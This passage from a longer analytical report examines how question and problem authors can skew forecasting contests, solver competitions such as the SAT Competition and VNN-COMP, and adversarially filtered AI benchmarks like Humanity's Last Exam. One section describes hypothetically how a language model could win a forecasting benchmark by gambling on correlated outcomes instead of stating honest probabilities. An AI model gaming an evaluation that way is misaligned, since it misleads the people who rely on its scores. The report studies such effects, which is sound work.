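Forecasters who propose questions can change the test for everyone, not just for themselves as they do when they skip questions. For example, Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), asked his readers for questions for the 2026 ACX/Metaculus contest in *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* and announced prizes of $150 to $700 for the ten best contributors. The previous year's contest had 33 questions and more than 4,500 participants.

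*ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* reported that readers had suggested all the new questions, and it listed the ten suggesters who shared $3,000 in prizes. The forecasters are competing for a separate $10,000, based on the forecasts they had in place on January 17.

People who suggested questions could apparently compete too. The general competition rules from Metaculus (2025) exclude employees of the site and its partners, along with their families and households, but don't mention people who suggest questions. Neither do the two announcements, although a contest's own rules can override the general ones. At least one suggester probably takes forecasting seriously, since an account with the same username is third on RAND's list of top finishers in another Metaculus contest, but that doesn't show that this person entered the ACX contest.

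Metaculus presumably made the final selection of questions, since it announced the winning suggestions and, according to Alexander, now does all the work of running the contest. If it did, the general rules give partial protection, because they bar the people who made the final selection from winning the forecasting prizes.

Neither Metaculus nor Alexander has reported testing whether suggesters do better on their own questions. A full test will not be possible until the outcomes are known at the end of 2026. It would only need to compare each suggester's results on their own questions with their results on everyone else's, and make the same comparison for other forecasters.

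Suggesting one question probably gives a forecaster only a small advantage. Suppose a suggester has researched a topic and knows that an event has an 80% chance, while the crowd says 50%. The suggester's expected advantage is 0.09 on that question, but less than 0.003 on the average of 33 questions. The prizes also give people a reason to suggest good questions instead of ones that favour them. The best suggester received $700, while an average share of the $10,000 among 4,500 entrants would be a little over $2.

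Several linked questions could matter more. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning." One way to do this is to bet heavily on a single event, such as an election, that affects many of the answers. If a suggester got five questions about the election's consequences into the contest, that bet would have a larger effect on their score. Whoever makes the final selection can prevent this by accepting only one or two of those questions.

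The readers as a group may also have more influence than any individual suggester. If they mostly follow American politics and AI, their suggestions will favour forecasters who follow the same topics, including those who suggested nothing. The same may be true of the Metaculus Cup, for which Metaculus also invites question submissions from its community.

### One list for every team

The US government did not let competing teams choose their questions in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a program that began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, wanted to find good ways of combining many people's forecasts. Several research groups built their own forecasting platforms and recruited forecasters, but all of them worked on the same questions, so no group could gain from having more favourable topics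 than the others.

IARPA wrote the 188 questions for the 2018 season of ACE's successor, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. It presumably wrote ACE's questions too, since the rival groups all had the same list. IARPA funded the research and had no team in the competition, so this arrangement comes close to held-out authorship.

The common list made comparisons between groups fairer, but not comparisons between individuals. In the 2018 season, members of one research group could choose how many questions to answer. The 326 who made at least five forecasts answered an average of 14 of the 188 questions. Researchers therefore had to adjust for the difficulty of the questions when comparing members of the group, as in exams that offer a choice of questions.

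### Questions for AI forecasters

Researchers also test language models on forecasting questions, often taken from sites where people bet or forecast. Paleka and colleagues warn that these questions reflect what each site's users care about. Polymarket has a disproportionate number of questions on cryptocurrency prices and sports. Manifold has many personal ones, such as "Will I go to the gym today?", where the person asking can decide the answer. ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines questions from several sources, leans heavily towards security and defence. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on these benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general, though they don't measure how much a different mix of questions would change the ranking of models.

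Paleka and colleagues also describe how a model could do well by gambling. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions whose answers all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest model answers 50% every time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A model that assumes one party will win scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Its expected score is 0.5, twice the honest model's, but half the time it comes top. They say it is unclear whether current models do this, because their forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. But if researchers test many models that favor different outcomes, the winner is likely to be one that happened to guess right.

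The number of linked questions therefore matters, and whoever assembles the test controls that number. In Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, however, the linked questions made little difference. Metaculus gave some related questions less weight, and when it recalculated the results without the weights, the same ten bots were at the top and only the eighth and tenth changed places.

Several groups of people supply the questions for these tournaments. Metaculus said in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* that most spring questions would come from the site's regular feed. For the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) announced a mix of main-site and custom questions but did not say who writes the custom ones. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) says the tournament questions come from the Metaculus community. A bot's developer could belong to that community and might have suggested a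 question that the bot later answered, but one question among 300 to 500 would hardly affect the ranking.

Software writes the questions for MiniBench, a smaller tournament that Metaculus runs every two weeks. At the start of 2026, the software used public data such as stock prices and Google search trends, and Metaculus planned to add questions written by language models.

Metaculus organises the tournament and also enters its own bots, so it is being evaluated too. But its bots can't win prizes, and the best of them finished 18th out of 173 in the spring. To compare bots with ten professional forecasters, Metaculus gave the professionals about a third of the bots' questions, drawn at random with some adjustments for scheduling. It chose the ten bots for the comparison by their results on the remaining questions, so lucky guesses on the questions used in the comparison couldn't help a bot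 get selected.

### Questions written by machine

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI write an entire set of questions. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research and forecasting tools. They started with 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies. AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and carry out tasks, turned these into 14,073 questions. Grading by other agents and the removal of duplicates reduced the set to 1,499. The agents wrote the questions in late September and early October 2025, asking whether events would happen by the end of December.

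The researchers then scored five models:

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |

About 29% of the answers were Yes, so someone who answered 29% to everything would have scored 0.21.

A language model can have an advantage on a test it wrote, but Bosse and colleagues don't say which model wrote their questions. Their table lists eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but only four had come out by early October 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are among the five models they scored, so unless the table leaves out the question writer, one or more of the scored models wrote the test. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest, can't have written the questions because it didn't exist yet, but it may belong to the same family as the model that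 did.

It isn't obvious that this would help. The researchers told the writing agents to aim for questions with a probability between 30% and 70%, and to set any numerical threshold where the outcome was most uncertain. A model that follows these instructions picks questions it is unsure about. A related model with the same beliefs would also answer close to 50% and could expect a poor score. Models related to the writer could then be at a disadvantage, much as a model is when someone keeps only the questions it gets wrong. Bosse and colleagues didn't test this, which could be done by having several different models write question sets and checking whether the ranking changes.

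Gemini 3 Pro had another role that could have helped it more. Three agents based on it decided each question's outcome, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. When a human expert checked 100 of the answers, two of the Yes or No decisions were wrong, and the agents had failed to cancel two other questions that had no valid answer. If 2% of all the answers were wrong, always in Gemini 3 Pro's favour, and its forecasts on those questions differed from GPT-5's by 20 percentage points, the errors would account for 0.008 of its 0.015 lead. This is a pessimistic guess, and Gemini 3 Pro would still be ahead.

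FutureSearch also used the questions to test its own forecasting method, in which an agent first breaks a question into smaller ones. The method improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 of the questions, chosen at random. FutureSearch had a stake in the result and had built the system that wrote the questions, but because the 500 were chosen at random, it didn't pick the ones that best suited its method.

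In all these cases, question writers have a limited advantage because the answers depend on later events. A model that wrote a question in October could not look up what would happen in December, whereas someone who sets a history question already knows the answer. The writer can still choose familiar topics and start researching them earlier. Writing habits can also hint at the answers. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always No. A forecaster who knew that the writer liked such questions could do well on them without researching any of the plans.

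This protection also depends on writing the questions before the events. To avoid waiting months for results, some researchers have models write questions from old news and then test other models on them. Paleka and colleagues examined one such set and found that even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes/no questions correctly, because the questions contained shortcuts to the answer. One question was whether a body would turn up inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that unless a body had already been found there.

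## Solver competitions in which entrants supply or vote on the test problems

Computer scientists hold yearly competitions between programs that solve logical problems. In two of them, one for SAT solvers and one for neural-network verifiers, the entrants also help choose the problems. A SAT solver works out whether any combination of values for the true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A neural-network verifier tries either to prove that a neural network meets a requirement for every input in a given range or to find an input that violates it. For example, the requirement might be that the network gives a photo the same label after any slight change to its pixels.

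Engineers use SAT solvers to check the designs of chips and software, among other things. Researchers have also used the SAT Competition's problem sets in hundreds of papers, according to *SAT Competition 2018* (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019).

A solver's developer can pick favourable problems much more easily than a forecaster can pick favourable questions, because the developer can check the result in advance by running the solver on each candidate problem.

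### Bringing your own problems

Since 2017, each team in the main track of the SAT Competition has had to submit 20 new problems that no earlier competition used. The rule is called "Bring your own Benchmarks" (SAT Competition, 2018). At least ten of the 20 must be hard enough that MiniSat, an older solver used for reference, can't solve them within a minute, but easy enough that the team's own solver can solve them within an hour. The 2026 rules keep both limits.

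The upper limit favours the team that submits the problem. In 2020, solvers had 5,000 seconds for each problem, more than an hour, so a team that follows the rule can expect its own solver to succeed on those ten but has no such assurance about its rivals' solvers.

Suppose a strong solver can solve 65% of the problems of some kind and a weaker one can solve 40%. On 20 random problems, the strong solver would solve 13 on average and the weaker one 8. Now suppose each team supplies ten problems that its own solver can solve. If the two solvers' successes are unrelated, the strong one would average 16.5 (its own ten plus 6.5 of the other team's) and the weaker one 14 (its own ten plus 4 of the other team's). The strong solver's lead falls from 5 problems to 2.5. In reality, good solvers tend to succeed on many of the same problems, so the lead would shrink less.

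An upper limit on difficulty is useful because a problem that nobody solves can't help to rank the solvers. Even in 2020, 84 of the 400 main-track problems went unsolved. The organisers could use some other solver to judge what is too hard. In the SAT Competitions of 2009 and 2011, they rated problems with a few of the best solvers from earlier years. Balint, Belov and colleagues, in *Overview and Analysis of the SAT Challenge 2012 Solver Competition*, warn that this approach can strongly bias the selection towards a particular solver. When each team uses its own solver, the problems from different teams are at least biased towards different solvers.

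### From 1,260 problems to 400

Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, describe how the organisers chose that year's problems:

1. They received 1,260 new problems from 27 authors. People could submit problems without entering a solver.
2. They discarded every problem that MiniSat solved in less than ten minutes, which left 1,012.
3. From each author's remaining problems, they drew at random up to seven that have a solution and up to seven that have none. If that came to fewer than 14, they added problems whose answer they didn't know, up to a total of 14.
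4. This produced 308 problems, and they removed eight at random to leave 300.
5. They added 100 problems from earlier competitions, avoiding the kinds already in the set.

The limit on each author removes any advantage from submitting many problems. Preiner submitted 393 bit-vector problems and Oostema submitted 14, and the test included 14 from each. The inclusion probability was therefore less than 4% for Preiner's problems and 100% for Oostema's. Fourteen problems are 3.5% of the test, whereas the SAT Competitions before 2012 let one submitter supply up to 10%.

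The random draw also prevents authors from choosing exactly which of their problems count, but they still choose the kind of problem. If a team submits 20 problems of a kind that suits its solver, any 14 of them will suit it too. Balint and colleagues point out that limits on each author have another weakness, because one person may submit several sets of problems that have little in common. Different authors may also submit similar problems. In 2020, three authors who each submitted cryptography problems together supplied 34 of the problems in the test.

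The rules allowed teams to submit problems that took MiniSat two minutes, but the ten-minute filter then removed them. One author submitted 40 problems based on a puzzle called Flood-It and had none accepted, presumably for this reason. Authors whose problems all had solutions, or all had none, could have at most seven selected. Froleyks and colleagues acknowledged both faults and said that future competitions would stop balancing each author's problems between those with solutions and those without. The 2026 call for problems, SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, listed the selection procedure as still to be announced.

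The 2020 organisers could not enter solvers, but they could submit problems. Heule, who helped to run the competition, supplied 14 problems about tournaments. He had no solver in the ranking, so this was close to having an outsider write the problems. They were very hard, and neither the first-placed nor the third-placed solver solved any of them.

A team has also seen its own problems and can adjust its solver to them. In 2018, the organisers altered every problem without changing its answer, and they didn't reveal the method until after the competition. This makes it harder to benefit from having seen a problem before, but it doesn't change the mix of problems.

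### How much a team could gain

Kissat-sat, by Armin Biere, won in 2020 by solving 264 of the 400 problems. The runner-up, Relaxed-newTech, solved 253. Biere supplied 14 of the problems, more than the gap of 11, so in principle they could have decided the result.

The same is true of the official score. A solver's score on a problem is the number of seconds it took, or 10,000 if it didn't finish in time, and the solver with the lowest average wins. One problem can therefore change the gap between two solvers' averages by at most 10,000/400 = 25 points, and 14 problems by at most 350, which is more than the 253 points by which Kissat-sat won.

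This is an upper limit. To reach it, Kissat-sat would have had to solve all 14 problems almost instantly while Relaxed-newTech failed on every one. The results show no sign of anything like this.

A team with several members can supply more than 14 problems. The third-placed solver, a version of CryptoMiniSat, came from a team of six. Two members, Soos and Shaw, each supplied 14 cryptography problems, which could have been worth up to 700 points. The solver finished 340 points behind the winner and 161 ahead of the next team.

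At least ten of the 27 problem authors have surnames that also appear in the list of solver teams. Those ten supplied about 130 of the 300 new problems, or about a third of the test when older problems are included. The share supplied by entrants may be higher, because the list seems to give a few other authors by their first names.

### Did entrants do better on their own problems?

Froleyks and colleagues don't compare every team's results on its own problems with its results on everyone else's. They report how the top three solvers did on the larger groups of new problems, which allows two partial checks.

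Biere supplied all 14 of the "anti-bandwidth" problems. His winning solver, Kissat-sat, came 26th out of 48 on these, with an average of 7,436 points, which means that it failed on at least seven of them. The version of CryptoMiniSat that came third overall did best on Biere's problems, and Relaxed-newTech came second. Including these problems reduced Kissat-sat's overall lead over Relaxed-newTech from about 319 points to 253.

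CryptoMiniSat didn't do especially well on its team's problems either. It came tenth on the 34 cryptography problems, 28 of which were from Soos and Shaw. The published results don't separate those 28 from the other six, so its rank on the 28 alone might have been a little different.

These two teams may not be typical. Biere submitted 187 problems, and the rule about what a team's own solver can handle applied to only ten. A team that submitted exactly 20 needed at least half of them to meet it. Teams with weaker solvers also had more to gain from choosing their problems well, and the article doesn't report their results separately.

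The choice of problems can affect a solver's rank. Across 11 groups of new problems, Kissat-sat ranked between 2nd and 41st, and a version of CryptoMiniSat ranked between 1st and 42nd. A team that knew which kinds of problem put its solver near the top could gain several places on that part of the test.

The organisers also tested whether the overall ranking depended on particular problems. In one check, they compared the main track with a separate track that used only the new problems, and the best solvers were the same in both. This shows that the 100 old problems made little difference, but it does not measure the effect of self-supplied problems, whose share rises from about a third to more than 40% when the old problems are dropped.

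In another check, Froleyks and colleagues removed one group of problems at a time and compared the new ranking with the original. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places a solver moves and n is the number of solvers, 48. Removing 13 problems from a set called HGen gave the lowest correlation, 0.9895, and even then the top five stayed the same. Removing any other group left the correlation above 0.99.

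This check covers some self-supplied problems, since all the anti-bandwidth problems were Biere's, but the correlation isn't sensitive to a change in one solver's position. If a solver falls k places and the k solvers below it each move up one, Σd² is k² + k. A team could therefore drop from 1st to 14th without its own problems, making Σd² 182, and the correlation would still be 0.9901.

Froleyks and colleagues say that their data "cannot show" whether the problems from solver authors have a systematic bias. They assume that the problems are representative as a whole, because each group comes from a different field and many come from current research. Competition results can't show whether the full set resembles the problems that users need to solve, but they could show whether each team did better on its own problems than its rivals did, as they partly do for Kissat-sat. The organisers could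 make that comparison for every team, since they know who submitted each problem and how long each solver took on it.

### Voting at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, gives entrants more influence. Teams and outsiders propose benchmarks, and the teams then vote on them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a benchmark needed votes from at least half the teams to enter the regular track, which decides the overall ranking. A benchmark with fewer votes went into an extended track if at least one team supported it. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9. Every proposed benchmark got at least one vote, so the teams excluded none of them.

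The competition used the same voting rule in 2024, the first year it had two tracks. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 regular benchmarks and 8 extended ones for that year.

There were few teams, so a few votes could decide which benchmarks counted. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one later withdrew, so a benchmark needed only four votes for the regular track. Each regular benchmark is worth up to 100 points, however many problems it contains, so cersyve, with 12 problems, had the same weight as safeNLP, with 1,080.

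Kaulen and colleagues don't say how each team voted. But on average, six of the seven ranked tools took part in each regular benchmark, compared with about three in each extended one. Teams may have voted for benchmarks their tools could handle. They may also have put less work into the extended benchmarks once they knew these would not affect the ranking.

The vote probably didn't help the winner, α,β-CROWN, which came first or tied for first on eight of the nine extended benchmarks. It may have mattered more for second place, which NeuralSAT took with 1,430 points to PyRAT's 1,228. If all 25 benchmarks had counted equally, PyRAT would have had 1,736 points and NeuralSAT 1,557. This calculation puts NeuralSAT at a disadvantage, since it has scores for only two of the extended benchmarks and might have entered more if they had counted.

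Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limit for each problem, as long as the limits add up to no more than six hours. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer within the limit and no bonus for being faster, so the choice of limit can change the scores substantially. If the proposer's tool needs 80 seconds for each problem and a rival's needs 120, a limit of 100 seconds gives the proposer's tool every point and the rival's none. They would tie if the limit were 150 seconds.

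The team behind the tool CORA chose a short time limit for one benchmark to encourage fast verification. CORA came fourth both on that benchmark and overall. Kaulen and colleagues don't report how the ranking would change with other time limits.

Teams had to lock their tools' settings before the organisers published the final problems. This limits how much teams can adjust a tool to individual problems, but they discuss the proposed benchmarks for months beforehand, and whoever proposes a benchmark knows it best.

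### Results on a team's own benchmarks

Tool teams or their members proposed seven of the 16 regular benchmarks and five of the nine extended ones:

| Proposer | Regular track | Extended track |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN team | NN4Sys (with outside researchers), CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, SoundnessBench | ViT, LSNC-ReLU, Yolo |
| Members of the nnenum team, one benchmark with a colleague | cGAN, LinearizeNN | VGGNet16 |
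| CORA team | CORA | none |
| A member of the NeuralSAT team, with a colleague | none | ReluSplitter |
| People outside the seven ranked teams | Collins RUL CNN, MetaRoom, cersyve, TLL Verify Bench, Dist Shift, safeNLP, SAT ReLU | ml4acopf, Traffic Signs Recognition |
| No proposer named | ACAS Xu, MalBeWare | CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace |

Raw scores can mislead because some benchmarks are easy for every tool. It is fairer to compare a tool's score with the average score of the other six. The next table gives that difference in points per regular benchmark, scoring a tool zero on any benchmark it didn't enter. The last column leaves those benchmarks out.

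| Tool | Own benchmarks | All others | Others it entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | +67 | +28 | +28 |
| nnenum | +4 | −26 | −13 |
| CORA | +33 | −7 | +2 |

All three tools did better against their rivals on their own team's benchmarks than on other benchmarks. A selection effect would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. If each tool were equally likely to do better or worse on its own team's benchmarks, all three would do better one time in eight. Also, CORA's figure comes from only one benchmark and nnenum's from two.

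Leaving these benchmarks out wouldn't change any of the three tools' places. CORA would still be fourth and nnenum sixth. nnenum scored lower than four other tools on cGAN, one of its own two benchmarks, and tied for first with five tools on the other.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, finished 136.7 points ahead of NeuralSAT, and 115.7 of those points came from the four benchmarks that its own team had proposed. It would still have won on the other 12 benchmarks alone, but by only 21 points, with 1,199 to NeuralSAT's 1,178.

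An alternative scoring method makes the contrast larger. The organisers also calculated the scores with a tiny tolerance, because small rounding differences between computers can make a valid counterexample fail when they check it. This showed that 19 of the 190 proofs claimed by the tool NNV on CIFAR100 were wrong. NNV fell from first place on that benchmark to a score of zero, and α,β-CROWN rose from 67.9 to 100. α,β-CROWN's overall lead over NeuralSAT grew to 239.9 points, of which all but 21 came from its own team's benchmarks.

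The most likely explanation is that these four benchmarks are hard. Several tools scored close to 100 on most of the others, which left the best tool little room to pull ahead. α,β-CROWN also did very well on some hard benchmarks that other people proposed. A member of the NeuralSAT team and a colleague proposed one of these, ReluSplitter, on which NeuralSAT has no score. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its problems, and the next best tool solved 77.

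But who proposed the benchmarks may still have affected how hard they were, and for which entrants. The α,β-CROWN team made the CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and removed the problems that a basic version of its own method could already verify. This made the tests harder, but it also removed problems on which a rival with a similar basic method could have tied. The team's later improvements were more likely to matter on the problems that remained.

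SoundnessBench shows how an entrant's expertise can be useful even when the entrant benefits from it. The α,β-CROWN team built this benchmark to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. Every problem has a counterexample, so any claimed proof is wrong, and the team designed some of the counterexamples to be hard for standard search methods to find. The team's own tool found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but claimed proofs for 12 other problems, and CORA claimed 18 proofs.

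Those 30 proofs must be wrong if the benchmark is built as described, yet NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for them under the main scoring. When the organisers applied the rounding tolerance, they penalised both tools instead. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may use the known answers where they exist. A false proof is a serious fault in a tool meant to check safety, and few outsiders would know how to build a test that detects one.

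### Why the organisers involve entrants

Competitions ask entrants for problems mainly because new ones are scarce. Before the SAT Competition required entrants to submit new problems, the organisers had to reuse many old ones. Reuse favours teams with enough computing power to tune their solvers on all the old problems. In the 2012 SAT Challenge, 289 of the 600 problems from real applications had already appeared in earlier competitions, and at most 20 were new submissions. Balint and colleagues called this reuse undesirable but unavoidable, because so few people had submitted new problems. In 2020, 300 of the 400 problems were new.

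The rule seems to have produced many of these. Of the ten problem authors whose surnames appear on the list of solver teams, six submitted exactly 20 problems, the minimum for a team. SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* (2018) invited teams that might struggle to meet the minimum to discuss other options with the organisers. Biere (2023), who has used the competition's problems to compare solvers from different decades, noted that recent sets focus on submitted problems.

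Other competitions need new problems for the same reason. In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report on an October 2025 seminar that brought together the organisers of many solver competitions. At the seminar, Malte Helmert discussed contests for planning software, where programs have to handle new types of task. Once a type of task is public, it is "burned" and the organisers have to invent another.

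Organisers also want variety and realism. The 2020 SAT problems included baseball line-ups, timetables and cryptography, a wide range for a small group of organisers to cover alone. The competition publishes its problems afterwards, so researchers also get new ones to work on each year. At VNN-COMP, teams have proposed benchmarks to encourage work on neglected questions. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, proposed one on vision transformers, a more complicated kind of network, so that more researchers would work on verifying them.

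These are good reasons to ask entrants for problems, but they don't require scoring a team on the problems it supplied. The organisers could leave those out of that team's score, a correction discussed in a later section. They can also look for more outside contributors. For example, Collins Aerospace, which had no verifier in the competition, proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark on predicting when aircraft parts will wear out, a task the company itself faces.

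Participants at the 2025 seminar agreed that problem sets should preferably be neutral, but accepted that organisers can't always guarantee this. They favoured explaining how organisers choose the problems and what the drawbacks are. They also discussed a new initiative, My Solver Times Out, which aims to make it easier to contribute problems and get credit for them. Its name suggests that it seeks problems the contributor's solver can't solve in time, whereas the SAT Competition requires each team to supply at least ten that its own solver can solve.

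## Crowdsourced benchmarks built from questions that chosen models fail

The SAT Competition throws out problems that an old solver can solve quickly, because easy problems don't separate good solvers. Makers of AI benchmarks face the same difficulty. By early 2025, the leading language models scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of academic questions, so its scores no longer separated them well. One remedy is adversarial filtering, in which benchmark makers use the mistakes of chosen models to decide which questions to keep.

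The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the paper of the same name as a replacement for benchmarks that had become too easy.

### How the exam got its questions

The organisers invited questions from the public. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries supplied the exam's questions, according to the later journal article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, though many appear in the author list as independent researchers. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper.

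Before submitting a question, a writer had to test it on GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions without an image were also tested on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. If a question called for an exact answer, all the models had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass with one model right, since that model might have guessed.

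Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the initial screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its writer improve it. About 6,000 candidates remained, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions from these. They published 2,500 and kept others private, to check later whether developers had fitted their models to the public ones. The reviewers checked that questions followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every answer in full.

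A writer earned nothing for a question that the models could answer, however good it was. The guidelines encouraged writers to change a question, for example by adding answer choices, if a model got it right through faulty reasoning. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, made of business questions, whose writers had to keep rewriting each question until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did badly enough. This took about 30 attempts per question on average.

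Repeated attempts also make a question more likely to pass by luck. If there is a 10% chance that the screening models all miss a question on any one attempt, a writer who tries seven times has a 52% chance of getting it through. EuroExec reduced this problem by averaging the model's results over five answers to each version.

### What filtering does to a ranking

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 45 of those are the same questions. A benchmark maker keeps only the 40 questions that A missed. B answered 15 of these correctly (60 − 45). On the new benchmark, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, though they scored the same on the full set.

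The size of the gap depends on how many questions both models answer correctly. If A and B had 57 right answers in common instead of 45, B would get only 3 of the 40 questions right, or 7.5%.

Filtering with both models would remove the unfairness between them, because only the 25 questions that both missed would remain and each would score zero. But a third model, C, would then have the advantage. If C also answers 60 of the original 100 questions correctly, including 10 of those 25, it scores 40% on the filtered set.

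A regains some points if someone runs it again, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose A always answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, always misses 30 and has an even chance on the other 20. On average, it gets 60 right and misses 40, and about 10 of the 40 come from the group of 20. When A takes the filtered test, it should get about 5 of those 10 right, which raises its score from 0% to 12.5% without any improvement in the model.

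The models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam also scored a little above zero on the finished test. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers attribute this to variation between runs and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They chose not to filter the questions again, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The differences between these four scores are also weak evidence of which model is better.

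One early result allows a rough check on whether the filter favoured models that weren't used for screening. DeepSeek R1, one such model, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1's score on the whole exam, so it had no obvious advantage. R1 may have shared most of the screening models' weaknesses, or it may have been a weaker model that the filter helped.

On EuroExec, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 came first of six models overall but second on the 100 questions that were hardest for Claude Haiku 4.5, another, much weaker Anthropic model. Models from one company may fail on similar questions, although the difference in rank could also be due to chance.

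### What filtering does to the answer key

Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 candidate questions, or 2%. A good model answers those 20 correctly, but its answers don't match the key, so the filter counts them as failures and keeps all 20. If the model misses 10% of the other 980 questions, the filter keeps those 98 too. The benchmark then has 118 questions, 17% of them with wrong keys.

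In general, if e is the share of candidates with wrong keys and m is the share of sound questions that the model misses, then

share of kept questions with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e) × m)

This assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The share rises steeply as the screening model gets better:

| Sound questions the model misses | Kept questions with wrong keys, if e is 2% |
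|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 51% |

Ambiguous questions get through for the same reason. A question looks difficult when the model answers a different reading from the one the writer had in mind. Organisers pay for questions that models fail, so a writer can also be paid for a question whose answer key is wrong.

About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the screen for Humanity's Last Exam. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. This is only an illustration, because some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones and reviewers later removed many questions. But it shows that the exam could end up with many faulty questions even if the writers were careful.

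### Audits of the exam

Several groups have looked for these faults:

| Audit | Questions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, general audit | Two samples of 200, with corrections after the first | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of answers in the public set |
| Organisers, health and science review | A set of biology, chemistry and health questions | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
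| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | 16 reference answers wrong or not physical |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol always missed | 86 faulty questions or answers |

The organisers carried out their second audit in response to FutureHouse, a research organisation that had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The share of disputed answers rose from 18% to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count an answer as disputed. In several cases, one reviewer knew something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. This is a good reason not to rely on a single auditor. But in the general audit, the organisers settled disputes by consensus with the question's author, who had a co-authorship and perhaps a prize at stake.

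Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed sound physics questions for an experiment on checking models' reasoning. They took the exam's text-only questions, removed those that were multiple-choice or only tested recall, and closely reviewed the remaining 99. They found wrong or unphysical answers to 16 of them, about 16%, which is close to the organisers' estimate of 15.4%.

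That count leaves out some other faults. Of the 90 questions intended for the main experiment, the team dropped 11 for reasons such as being ill-posed or having more than one defensible answer, and it corrected the answers to 14 of the remaining 79. In total, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) had some kind of problem. The review was not entirely independent, because Yeadon also contributed to the exam.

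The highest figure comes from Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists, most of them at Yale, examined 98 text-only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had missed on every attempt. They judged that 86 had a faulty question or answer. In four other cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, and the remaining eight were the model's mistakes.

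The 88% applies only to the physics questions that a strong model missed, not to all the physics questions on the exam. By examining only those, the auditors in effect filtered the exam a second time, and the formula predicts that such a set will contain many errors. Still, the 86 faulty questions came from 202 text-only physics questions, so at least 43% of those had a fault by the auditors' standard. The auditors counted not only wrong answers but also other faults, such as leaving out an assumption needed to reach a single answer.

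### Experiments from 2021

Researchers had seen both problems in much weaker models. Those models were small and needed separate training for each task, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they include comparisons that nobody can make with Humanity's Last Exam alone.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models separately to filter the same four sets of questions. Two sets asked whether one sentence follows from another, and two tested common sense. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions. They removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process until few such questions remained.

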